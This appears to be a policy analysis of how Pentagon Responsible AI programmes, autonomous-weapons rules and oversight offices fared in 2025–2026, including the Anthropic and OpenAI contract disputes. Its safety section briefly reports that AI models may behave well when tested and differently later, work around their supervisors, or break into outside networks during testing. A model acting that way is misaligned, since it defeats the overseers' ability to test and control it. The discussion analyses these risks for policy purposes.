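Bot Mutiny reported that the Marine Corps told GAO that tools were missing from the classified environment. The remark may refer to more than the toolkit, but it is consistent with the marketplace listing, which gives the toolkit's hosting levels as IL2 and IL5, both for unclassified data.

These are impact levels, the Pentagon's categories for how sensitive the information in a cloud service can be. IL2 covers information cleared for public release and other low-sensitivity unclassified material. IL5 covers controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but is restricted by law or policy, such as some technical data. The CDAO also uses IL5 for GenAI.mil. Secret information needs IL6, which the listing does not include.

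A team with a classified system can therefore use the toolkit only for the parts it can describe without revealing secrets. In the drone example, IL5 would allow the team to discuss its general plan for testing in snow. But if a sensor's failure rate were secret, the team could not enter it, even though it is the most important number in the assessment.

In early 2024, Johnson and Hanna planned versions of the toolkit for classified ("high-side") networks. Brooks's plans from August 2024 and Johnson's from September 2025 do not include them. Staff can easily copy the toolkit's questions onto a classified network because they are public text. The software tools are harder to move because each needs security approval there, and the saved assessments would need their own secure storage.

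### What outsiders can keep

The CDAO treats the information on the toolkit's site as public and lets people copy and distribute it unless a page indicates otherwise, asking only for appropriate credit. If the Pentagon dropped the toolkit, a company, university or allied government could keep using the SHIELD questions and DAGR. Most of the software on the tools list comes from other developers, under their own licenses, and would not disappear with the site.

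Outsiders would lose the parts that depend on the department, including the incident reports, any lessons from completed projects, and whatever the CDAO has added at IL5. Users with accounts could also lose their saved work, so it would be safer to export it now. JSON is better for reuse, though a PDF is easier to give to a reviewer.

Anyone copying the toolkit should save the figures as well as the text, because DAGR's scoring matrix is in a figure. Both versions of the questions are worth keeping, with the date of each copy. The later version is probably closer to what Pentagon teams see, but only the earlier one has questions about civil rights and ethical tradeoffs. An organization could fix the toolkit's main weakness by having someone outside the project team set the thresholds for the gates.

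## Whether directives and laws last longer than memos

The toolkit is not binding, and the principles behind it rest on a memo. Recent events only partly support the idea that putting this kind of work into a directive or a law would protect it. Two Pentagon offices that exist by act of Congress were still open in mid-2026, more than a year after the department's leaders set out to shrink one and close the other. But the first lost about three-quarters of its authorized civilian positions within weeks, and the second lost about four-fifths of its staff within a year.

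### How long agencies and reforms survive

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), by the political scientist David Lewis, found that 62% of the US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended. People who study government had assumed that agencies almost never do. Lewis used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that an agency will end in a given year if it has lasted until then. Political turnover was one of the main things that raised this chance.

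A follow-up by Daniel Carpenter and Lewis, *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), found that an agency's risk of being abolished rises during its first years and falls later, perhaps because politicians need time to decide whether it is worth its cost. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which closed after four years, fits this pattern, though one case is weak evidence.

The evidence comparing laws with executive action is more indirect. In *Agencies by Presidential Design* (2002), William Howell and Lewis examined 425 agencies established between 1946 and 1995. Those created by presidents and their officials were significantly less insulated from presidential control than those created by Congress. Insulation includes features such as fixed terms for an agency's leaders or a place outside the cabinet departments. In a 2004 article, Lewis found that insulated agencies last longer.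 Together these results suggest that agencies created by law last longer, but the reason may be the insulation Congress adds rather than the law itself. An office inside the Pentagon, under a Secretary who can reassign its staff, has little insulation even if Congress created it.

These studies also measure only whether an agency ended, so an office that shrinks from 40 people to nine counts as surviving. Small teams like the Responsible AI Division rarely appear in such data.

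Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) comes closer to the Pentagon's situation, because it follows policies after Congress has enacted them. Airline deregulation lasted because Congress abolished the board that had controlled fares and routes, and airlines then built their businesses around the new rules. The 1986 tax reform, which removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, did not last nearly as well, because Congress remained free to add new breaks and soon did. Patashnik concluded that a reform is safest when it breaks up the old arrangements and gives powerful groups a reason to defend the new ones. His handful of famous cases can't show how often reforms fail, but his explanation suggests a weakness in Responsible AI, since few companies or commanders would lose much if the toolkit vanished.

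### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, has lasted better than any other Pentagon policy in this field. The department issued it in November 2012 under President Obama, kept it through Trump's first term, and reissued it in January 2023 under Biden. It was still in force when Trump returned in 2025, the third change of party in the White House since 2012.

The 2023 text has five main requirements:

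- Designers must build each weapon so that the people who command and operate it can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.
- The department must test weapons realistically, including against an enemy who adapts, to show that they work as expected and that failures are unlikely.
- A weapon must complete its attacks within the limits of time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask its operator for further instructions.
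- Any use of AI in these weapons must be consistent with the AI Ethical Principles and the Pathway.
- Senior officials must review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development begins, and again before the military fields them.

The fourth requirement gives the 2020 principles more force than they have on their own, but only for weapons. A program that merely recommends targets to an analyst is probably outside the directive's scope. Some human-supervised defensive systems, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles, are also exempt from the review, and the deputy secretary can waive it when there is an urgent military need.

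*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes the directive as requiring human oversight of autonomous weapons, which is broadly true, but the directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has never had a clear definition. This vagueness may have helped the directive survive, because leaders with quite different views of autonomous weapons have all been able to accept it.

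In NSPM-11, Trump ordered the Pentagon to produce an updated version of the directive within 90 days, by September 3, 2026. That gave officials about 62 working days, while the department's own timetable allows at least 98 for a substantive change to a directive. On that timetable, they would have finished in late October. As of early December, no new version or planned changes were publicly known, so the 2023 text presumably still applies. The defense authorization act for 2024 requires the Secretary to notify the armed services committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, so committee staff should be able to confirm whether the 2023 text still applies.

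When the update appears, the first thing to check is whether it still mentions the AI Ethical Principles. Officials could delete that mention without changing the 2020 memo, and the principles would then lose their strongest link to actual weapons. Shortening the list of systems that need senior review, or making waivers easier to get, would have a larger practical effect.

### The operational test office

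The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs the office that checks whether new weapons work in realistic combat conditions. Congress created the office in 1983, after rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York failed its tests. The Senate approved it 91 to 5, as members of both armed services committees noted in an August 2026 letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The director reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary, and few Pentagon offices have better legal protection.

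On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, including at most one senior executive, and 15 military staff. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), allowed seven days to send layoff notices and end all contractor support. It also put the office's senior executives on leave immediately. Hegseth cited an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" which got in the way of fielding weapons quickly. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. Lawmakers were still asking for the analysis behind that number fifteen months later.

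Estimates of the staff cut at the Pentagon's testing office range from about half to about three-quarters because they use different baselines. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted the people who worked there, including military staff. The higher figures come from GAO's count of civilian positions, reported in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

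| Measure | Before | Limit in the order | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian and military staff | 94 | 45 | 52% |
| Filled civilian positions | 106 | 30 | 72% |
| Authorized civilian positions | 126 | 30 | 76% |

The office later regained some positions. It had 45 civilian positions in January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), or 36% of the number authorized before the order.

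Hegseth ordered the office to deliver its "core statutory function" and drop its "non-statutory" work. Congress presumably meant the duties in the law as a minimum, but Hegseth treated them as close to a maximum. Anyone drafting a law to protect an office should expect a hostile leader to read it the same way and cut any duty the drafters left out because it seemed obvious.

GAO found that the office had lost much of its ability to oversee testing. The staff who assess individual programs told the auditors that they had more programs to cover, some in fields they did not know well, such as electronic warfare. GAO also reported that ending a support contract had disrupted access to test data for about two months, and that a shortage of secure workspace made it harder to oversee classified programs. The office's oversight list had between 237 and 266 programs from 2021 to 2024, but only 173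 in 2025.

That last figure overstates the damage, because some programs left the list after finishing their tests, merging with others or being canceled. Much of the other evidence comes from staff describing their own workload, and they have an interest in getting their colleagues back. As Defense News notes, GAO identified a risk, not a confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops, but an office that has lost its electronic warfare experts is less likely to discover such a case.

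Congress had protected the office but not its senior deputy directors, whom the order also removed. Their rank, roughly equal to that of a two-star general, had helped them in disputes with the services. They had also carried the office's knowledge from one administration to the next, and the Office of Senator Warren quotes GAO's finding that they had provided continuity "across changes in Administrations and Directors". More junior staff took on the deputies' work in addition to their own.

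One of the office's powers does not depend directly on its size. By law, a major weapon program cannot go into full production until operational testing is complete and the office's director has reported on it. There is no public sign that the department has ignored this rule, but the department may be able to avoid it. Many new projects use a fast track called the middle tier of acquisition, which falls outside the office's formal mandate. As of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 such projects, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more. The office's staff told GAO that the services could use the fast track to escape required testing.

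Congress responded to the cuts with section 904 of the 2026 defense authorization act, which requires the Secretary to request enough money each year for the director to carry out the office's duties. Arms Control Today reports that the Pentagon's next budget request cut the office's funding by two-thirds. "Enough" is a matter of opinion, so the department can claim to have complied. Congressional appropriators also asked the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganization had affected testing, but the office had not sent a report by May 2026.

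By the end of July 2026, the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its website. The lawmakers call this a breach of the law and want the reports restored. But the passage they quote only requires the director to send Congress an unclassified version, and does not mention a website. If Congress wants the public to have access, it would be safer to put a publication requirement in the law.

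### The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence

The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence advises military commands on how to avoid harming civilians and what to learn from cases of harm. Section 1082 of the 2023 defense authorization act requires the Secretary to operate it. An older law also requires the department to have a policy on civilian casualties and a senior civilian official in charge of it.

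Until January 2025, this program looked a lot like Responsible AI. The Pentagon published its plan for reducing civilian harm in August 2022, two months after the Pathway, with 133 actions under 11 objectives. A May 2026 evaluation by the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that hiring was slow, that progress was not tracked reliably, and that a steering committee took until December 2024 to settle who was responsible for each action. The committee is not known to have met since that month, and the Responsible AI Working Council stopped meeting around the same time. The main legal difference was that Congress had required the center to exist but had never required a Responsible AI Division.

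That law did prevent a formal closure. In February 2025, the acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army each proposed eliminating or greatly reducing the center. The department needed Congress to repeal the law first, and asked it to do so on May 29, two days after the order on the test office. Congress left the law in place. The Daily Herald reported that the center's staff feared Hegseth would gut it even without congressional approval to close it.

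Hegseth had still not announced a decision on the department's civilian harm work by April 2026, according to the inspector general, but other officials acted as if he had. The Army stopped paying for a database of civilian harm, and staff left or moved to other jobs. An official at one command said the command had largely given up its civilian harm staff and duties by March 2025. The evaluators had rated seven of the 11 objectives "mostly complete" in February 2025, but the department had not fully carried out any of the 11 by the deadline that September.

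The center went from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to a report obtained by The Intercept (2026). Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* gives a later figure of seven. Its author works for the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group. The group also found that Congress provided $11.6 million for this work in 2026. The department had earlier estimated that its plan needed $72.8 million, and it appears to have requested nothing for 2027.

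The center had kept about 22% of its staff, while the Responsible AI Division, which had no such law to support it, had 30% of its positions filled in February 2026. The figures are not strictly comparable, but there is no sign in them that the law protected the center's staff.

The department said it was obeying the law. Under Secretary Elbridge Colby told the inspector general that the center still had a full-time staff, and that the department had appointed the senior official required by the other law. The evaluators disagreed because the law gives the center specific tasks, and the abandoned database was supposed to support three of the center's nine purposes. They asked for a plan to comply, but Colby saw no need for one, and the recommendation remained unresolved. Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Secretary of the Army, "You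 are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm," as quoted in Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026).

Smith and the inspector general have the better reading. If operating the center only meant having some full-time staff, two employees would be enough, and Congress would have had no reason to list the center's tasks. But neither could make the department rehire anyone, because the inspector general can only make recommendations and Smith belonged to the minority party.

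Pressure from inside the military may achieve more. ProPublica found that Hegseth had polled senior commanders before making the cuts, and that all of them had opposed reductions (Fadel and Bowman, 2026, *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*). Commanders kept pressing for the program during the war with Iran, after a strike on a girls' school killed more than 160 people. By August 2026, a proposal would have raised the number of civilian harm experts across the military from about two dozen to about 70, compared with more than 150 at the peak, but Hegseth had not approved it.

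This is close to what Patashnik would predict. The program's best defenders were officers who had used it and thought it helped them do their jobs. The law probably helped by keeping in place an office and a legal duty that they could rebuild around. Responsible AI has no comparable group of commanders publicly asking for its staff to return.

### What a law has to fix

What happened to the two offices depended on what exactly Congress had put into law.

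| What the law fixes | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| An office's existence | Both offices | Both stayed open |
| A responsible official | Civilian casualty policy | The department named one and claimed to have complied |
| An office's tasks | The center's nine purposes | The Army stopped funding a database meant for three of them |
| An adequate budget request | The test office | The next request cut funding by two-thirds |
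| Reports to Congress | The test office's annual reports | The office took the public copies offline |
| A condition on projects | Testing before full production | No known breach, but fast-track projects may avoid it |

The department mostly kept to the requirements that leave little room for argument. It is easy to check whether an office exists, but whether it has "enough" money is a matter of judgment. Congress could make staffing just as easy to check by requiring the CDAO to keep at least eight of its ten Responsible AI positions filled and to report any vacancy lasting more than 90 days. Under such a rule, the department could not have claimed to comply with only three people in place. It could still have filled the other five required positions with unqualified people, or assigned the team other work.

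Precise rules also have drawbacks. A law that fixes the size and structure of an AI office in 2026 could easily be wrong by 2029, and Congress is slow to correct its mistakes. Hegseth's treatment of the test office also suggests that the more precisely a law lists an office's duties, the easier it is to cut everything else the office does. These problems are smaller for conditions on projects, such as a test that a weapon must pass before production. Such conditions do not fix an office's design, and they give managers a reason to keep enough testers employed, since their projects cannot proceed without them.

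Enforcement is weak in every case. Outsiders can rarely get a court to rule on how the Pentagon staffs an office, so enforcement usually falls to Congress, which can hold hearings or withhold money but may do neither if the majority supports the Secretary.

### What Congress has already enacted on military AI

Congress has legislated on responsible military AI several times, mostly by asking for information:

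- Section 235 of the 2021 defense authorization act gave the Pentagon 180 days to assess whether it had the ability, resources and expertise to ensure that the AI it buys is ethically and responsibly developed. It did not forbid the department to buy AI that falls short.
- Section 251 of the 2024 act created the duty to notify Congress of changes to Directive 3000.09.
- Section 1066 of the 2025 act requires yearly reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
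- Section 1533 of the 2026 act requires a team led by the CDAO to develop a department-wide way of assessing AI models. The deadlines were June 2026 for setting up the team and June 2027 for the framework. Assessments of major AI systems are due by January 2028.

The 2026 act also calls for a steering committee on the future of AI, including artificial general intelligence.

None of these laws adopts the five principles or establishes the Responsible AI Division. The 2021 provision comes closest to the principles in subject, but it only required a one-time study. The notice and reporting requirements can't prevent bad decisions, but they make them harder to hide from the committees.

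Section 1533 is the most promising because it should produce results for particular systems. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board also can't waive it. But the law largely leaves the choice of standards to the department. The CDAO could write tests that a dangerous model would fail, or build the framework around the "model objectivity" that Hegseth wants. It also has to do this work while most of its Responsible AI positions are vacant. A committee aide could begin by asking whether the team exists and who is on it.

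### The 2027 defense bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in June 2026, when it approved its draft of the 2027 defense authorization act 18 to 9. The AI provisions largely follow a bill from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and include parts of another that Senator Mark Kelly wrote with a House colleague. The committee's Republican majority accepted these provisions into the base text. Arms Control Today describes the committee as largely endorsing autonomous weapons, since it also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Rules that assume wide use of AI and have support from both parties are probably more likely to survive than a narrowly passed ban would be.

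The draft would put Directive 3000.09's review process and its standard of human judgment into law. It would also require that autonomous weapons and military AI systems:

- allow human operators to supervise them, and to intervene or shut them down;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that let people take manual control;
- give operators adequate data for monitoring them;
- keep records of the data and logic used to select targets;
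- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and the department's own policies.

Another provision would set up a repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The draft would also ban the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not include a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

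These rules would turn much of the "governable" and "traceable" principles into law for the systems they cover. Traceability would gain the most, because NSPM-11 has no matching term for it. If a weapon struck the wrong building, investigators could demand the record of how it had selected the target. The incident repository would give legal backing to an idea that the RAI Toolkit only encourages. The rules have no clear counterpart to the "equitable" principle.

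O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that Kelly's provision would effectively override any conflicting parts of the update that Trump ordered. But the committee kept the word "appropriate", so the department would still decide how much human judgment a given weapon needs. The more specific rules on shutdown and record-keeping would be harder to weaken.

The draft relies on the operational test office to ensure that these systems work in realistic conditions and are robust enough to minimize failures. Congress would be giving a large new job to an office with about a third of its former civilian positions. It could instead have set a minimum number of AI testers or specified what happens to projects the office has no time to examine. Without such a provision, the department could follow the new law no better than it has followed the one on the Civilian Protection Center.

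The provisions were not known to be law as of early December 2026. The House Armed Services Committee approved its own bill on June 4 (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). The full House had passed a version by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the Senate committee's draft. The watchdog group POGO (2026) has since described the bill as "almost done", but the two chambers still have to agree on a final text, and negotiators often drop or soften provisions that only one chamber wants. The provisions to check for in the final text are the shutdown requirement, the targeting records and the review process.

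## What safety advocates can rely on, and how to decide where to put effort

People who work on AI safety can rely on the Pentagon to want AI that works under pressure and that its own commanders can switch off, but they should not rely on its Responsible AI offices to stop a dangerous project or defend limits on lawful uses of AI. Those offices had no visible part in the biggest test so far, the department's 2026 dispute with the AI company Anthropic. This is a reason for most outside groups to choose work that stays useful whoever runs the Pentagon, although a group that cares mainly about the next few years could reasonably choose to help the offices.

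### How far the two sides want the same thing

The worries that set AI safety apart as a field are about advanced systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, or that people can no longer correct. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) includes a mild version of these worries among its undisputed facts. It says large language models can produce responses that diverge from the goals of the people who trained them. The risk grows when a model acts with little or no supervision.

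Responsible AI and AI safety overlap most in testing. Someone checking whether a targeting program works in snow and someone checking whether an AI agent stays within its permissions both need realistic conditions, good records and the freedom to report a bad result. The Responsible AI Division's red teaming of frontier models is useful to both fields. Advocates of both also want a named person responsible for each system and a way to turn it off.

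The governable principle calls for an off switch on the assumption that a misbehaving system is like a faulty machine, which someone will notice and disconnect. Safety researchers also worry about a model that behaves well in tests and differently afterwards, or that works around the people supervising it. In The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, pointed to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that models had broken into other companies' networks during testing. A team filling in the SHIELD questionnaire would probably miss that kind of behavior unless it also ran tests designed to provoke it.

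Responsible AI also works project by project, while many safety concerns are about a whole model. A hidden fault in a commercial model used by 1,000 projects affects all of them, and each team may assume that someone else has checked for it.

The aims can conflict on speed, because Pentagon officials have always presented Responsible AI as a way to adopt AI faster, while many safety advocates would keep advanced AI out of weapons until methods for controlling it improve. The principles also put few limits on what a working system may be used for. A reliable, well-documented program for monitoring Americans, with an off switch and a responsible official, could satisfy all five principles. An advocate mainly concerned with surveillance or the concentration of power therefore has much less in common with the division than an advocate who works on testing does.

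### The arguments over reliance

One argument for relying on the department is that commanders need systems that work. Plumb and Horowitz argue that Pentagon staff already use the department's guardrails to protect against "catastrophic risks". The best reply is that commanders can want a system to work without wanting outsiders to check it. The division cannot stop a project, so a commander in a hurry can overrule its advice. Its defenders could answer that managers are more open with an adviser than with an inspector, which is often true.

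But commanders learn fastest about failures that happen often. They would soon notice a drone that crashed on every tenth flight, while a model that failed once in 100,000 uses could go unnoticed through years of exercises. Their interest in reliability is a good reason to expect work on common failures, but a much weaker reason to expect work on the rare, severe failures that safety advocates worry about most.

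Career staff and technical methods can also outlast political slogans. Johnson is the best example, since his division kept the toolkit and took on red teaming under a motto written to please new leaders. But most of the division's positions were vacant in early 2026, and methods need people to keep them up to date. The vacancies do less damage to methods that outsiders can maintain, which is a good reason for the division to publish its methods.

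Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, makes the strongest argument based on NSPM-11. He writes for CFR that the memorandum treats "speed and safeguards as joint requirements rather than a trade-off". He points out that the government under Biden ran voluntary tests of frontier models through a civilian standards body, while Trump's approach makes assurance a term of the contract. In that respect the new policy is stronger. Horowitz, also writing for CFR, questions whether anyone trusts this White House to carry it out.

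Political appointees also decide what words like "reliability" and "controllability" mean in practice, as Hegseth did with "Responsible AI". But a presidential memorandum defines these two words, and a Secretary can't rewrite it. He could still approve very easy tests for them.

The last argument for relying on the program is the department's own claim that trust speeds adoption. If that is true, even leaders who care only about speed have a reason to keep it. But Annett and Giordano, who work at the Pentagon's National Defense University though they write in a personal capacity, warn in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026) that competition can "reduce institutional tolerance for deep evaluation". A voluntary toolkit is especially vulnerable to this pressure because a rushed team can skip it.

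Events in 2026 mostly support the view that rapid AI adoption does not depend on the Responsible AI program, because GenAI.mil spread quickly despite the division's vacancies. The program's defenders can reply that drafting a memo with a chatbot takes far less trust than following its advice in combat, and that one bad accident could set adoption back by years. That is plausible, but leaders may not act on it until such an accident happens.

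### What the Anthropic dispute tested

In July 2025 the CDAO awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million to develop AI for the department. That fall, the two sides began discussing whether to put Anthropic's model, Claude, on GenAI.mil. The department told the company to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

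On weapons, Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law was out of date. Fortune (2026) explains that AI can automatically combine scattered records, such as a person's location, finances and search history, into a detailed picture of their life, and can do this for huge numbers of people. Some legal experts also saw a possible gap in the law.

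The Pentagon held that the law already set the limits and that no company should add to them. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors would never have "any veto power" over the department. The Pentagon's best argument came from Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the CDAO, who said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A commander would struggle to plan an operation that depended on such a call.

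Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on similar grounds. He argues that a company may turn down government business, but that a vendor creates uncertainty for military operations when it reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system. The weakness of this view is that Congress has said little about military AI, and where no law applies, the limits are mostly the Pentagon's own policies, which it can change.

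On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. He then applied it under two different laws, and the resulting cases went different ways:

- On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the first designation. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. She accepted that the department could choose another vendor, but not that it could impose much wider penalties.
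- On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority cited the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.
- On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favor since 2018.

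As of early December, no further ruling was publicly known, so the September decision stood. Neither court decided whether Claude was safe enough for autonomous weapons or whether existing law protects Americans from AI surveillance.

Both sides relied on these models being hard to predict. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, worried that "the model is still unpredictable", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic gave much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. In California, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the problem is not specific to one company.

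An assurance office exists to assess how reliably a model behaves and in which uses. But the US District Court for the Northern District of California does not mention any Responsible AI office in its account of the negotiations and the designation. The chief information officer supplied the risk analysis, and Michael wrote the four-page memo containing the whole rationale. The CDAO appears only as the office that made the 2025 award.

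The department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before operational use. Michael warned of hidden biases and of "drift" in the model's behavior, but the government's file contained no explanation of why those tests would miss these problems. The Responsible AI Division may have given advice in private, but none appears in the official justification.

Anthropic's limits would have been hard to enforce even if the Pentagon had accepted them, because they were only contract terms. The company could not see the department's prompts to Claude and had no technical means of blocking a forbidden use.

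### How far OpenAI's agreement depends on Pentagon policy

OpenAI signed a deal for classified networks on February 27, the day Hegseth announced the designation. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, observers suspected that these limits were weaker than Anthropic's, or even ineffective, because Hegseth had just rejected Anthropic's similar ones.

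The contract allows "all lawful purposes", subject to several protections. After a backlash, the two sides agreed on stronger wording about surveillance, and OpenAI published it on March 2. They had not yet formally signed it when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) appeared the next day.

| Protection | What it depends on | Could the Pentagon weaken it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's system will not "independently direct" autonomous weapons where the rules require human control | Law, regulation or "Department policy", with no date | Probably, by changing the policy |
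| Autonomous systems must pass rigorous tests | Directive 3000.09, dated January 25, 2023 | Probably not, if the date fixes the text |
| No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons | "Applicable laws" and the contract's own wording | Partly, by reading "intentionally" narrowly |
| Use only through the cloud, with OpenAI's safety software | OpenAI's control of its own software | Not without OpenAI's agreement |

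OpenAI says that later policy changes will not matter, because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". The published wording supports this for the testing clause, which cites the directive by date. It is less clear for the clause on human control, which mentions "Department policy" without a date. That clause may also do little even now, because it applies only where a rule requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each strike.

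The technical protections are stronger because they do not depend on how the Pentagon interprets its own policies. OpenAI runs safety software in the cloud, and its staff with security clearances work alongside the government. But OpenAI plans to keep updating that software, and NSPM-11's rule on material changes by vendors might require the company to ask its customer for permission to block a newly discovered kind of misuse.

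The full contract is not public, and the released parts are confusing. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a version that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was the department's draft and that the company rejected the language. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. The government blacked out an entire section on "System Oversight" in the version dated February 27.

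A low refusal rate is not always dangerous. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had trouble with Claude because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, which refused some legitimate requests. But without seeing the full contract, outsiders can't tell which refusals the Pentagon wanted to remove or who is supposed to oversee the result.

### Choosing where to put effort

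A group with limited time and money could choose its work as follows:

1. Name the failure to prevent and the person who could prevent it. "Make military AI safer" is too vague. "Stop a program manager from fielding an agent that nobody has tested for ignoring a stop command" is specific enough to plan around.
2. Drop every option that would not reach that person or change what they can do.
3. For each remaining option, estimate the yearly benefit, how long it would last, and what would be left if the office closed. Multiply the total by the chance of success.
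4. Ask whether someone else would do the work anyway, and whether the group's name would make a weak program look stronger than it is.
5. Write down in advance what would be a good enough reason to stop.

There are five main options, and they suit different problems.

**Helping an office** can change projects quickly, including some that outsiders will never hear about. For example, a lab could lend the Responsible AI Division a red-teaming expert. This makes most sense when the division has a definite task and a named person to work with, and much of the value may disappear when that person leaves. Labs will probably also face some suspicion. The four big AI companies agreed in 2025 to forecast risks for the Pentagon, and Khlaaf objected that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the dangers of their own products.

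**Building a public tool or test method** can help companies, allies and other agencies as well as the Pentagon. Johnson listed the toolkit's mapping to MIL-STD-882E, the military's system safety standard, among its features. A method that fits an established standard would be easier for contractors to adopt than one that depends on the toolkit. But nobody has to use a public tool or method, and AI tests can go out of date quickly.

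**Training people** spreads knowledge, because they take it with them when they change offices. The right people are hard to find because the department cannot yet fully identify its AI workforce. Courses for testers and contracting officers are a fairly safe choice, because those jobs will exist whatever happens to Responsible AI.

**Seeking a law** is the best option for limits on what the Pentagon may do, which no advisory office can impose. Nguyen wants Congress to put into law the revised autonomous weapons rules, the assurance mechanisms and the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, and to pay for independent evaluation. The chance of success is usually low. The wording matters a great deal, since the Pentagon has followed precise requirements better than vague ones.

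**Supporting auditors** helps most when the problem is missing information. GAO has published its own AI accountability framework, and the Pentagon included its principles in the 2023 AI strategy, which GAO accepted as meeting an earlier recommendation. Pentagon leaders cannot close GAO, though they can ignore its advice. Outside experts can help by giving congressional staff precise questions for the next audit request.

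### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose a group can afford one project. It could help the Responsible AI Division set up a better review process, which would produce 10 units of benefit a year while the division can run it. Or it could build a public test suite, which would produce 5 units a year for its users. The group counts benefits from 2027 through 2036. It treats the division as closed if the division loses the staff to run the reviews, even if it still formally exists.

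If the division has a 10% chance of closing in an ordinary year and a 50% chance in a year when a new administration takes office, and that happens in 2029 and 2033, the chance that it is still working is 90% at the end of 2027, 81% at the end of 2028, about 41% at the end of 2029 and 11% at the end of 2036. Adding the chances for all ten years gives about 3.6 expected years of work, or 36 units of benefit at 10 units a year. The test suite gives 5 units a year for ten years, or 50 units.

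| Assumptions | Helping the division | Public test suite |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 36 | 50 |
| No extra risk at a change of administration | 59 | 50 |
| The test suite loses 20% of its value each year | 36 | 22 |
| Only 2027 through 2030 count | 25 | 20 |

The test suite comes out ahead at first, but changing the assumptions can reverse the result. Helping the division is better if the risk of closure at a change of administration is below about 24%, or if the test suite loses more than about 7.5% of its value each year. The yearly loss is probably the bigger worry, because a set of test questions for today's frontier models could be nearly useless in two years. A general method, such as breaking down results by operating conditions, should last much longer.

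With the original numbers, the test suite's total benefit does not overtake the division's until 2033. Someone who expects the most dangerous period to come before then should lean toward helping the division, even though it may not last.

The group can often avoid the choice by developing a test with the division and publishing it under a license that lets others maintain it. The same arithmetic applies to a campaign for a law. A 10% chance of winning a rule worth 40 units a year for ten years has an expected value of 40 units, more than helping the division but less than the test suite.

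### When to change course

A group helping the division should publish what it has and move on if Johnson leaves without a successor, or if nobody there has answered its messages for two months. It should consider doing more if the division fills several vacancies, or can name a project whose design changed on the division's advice.

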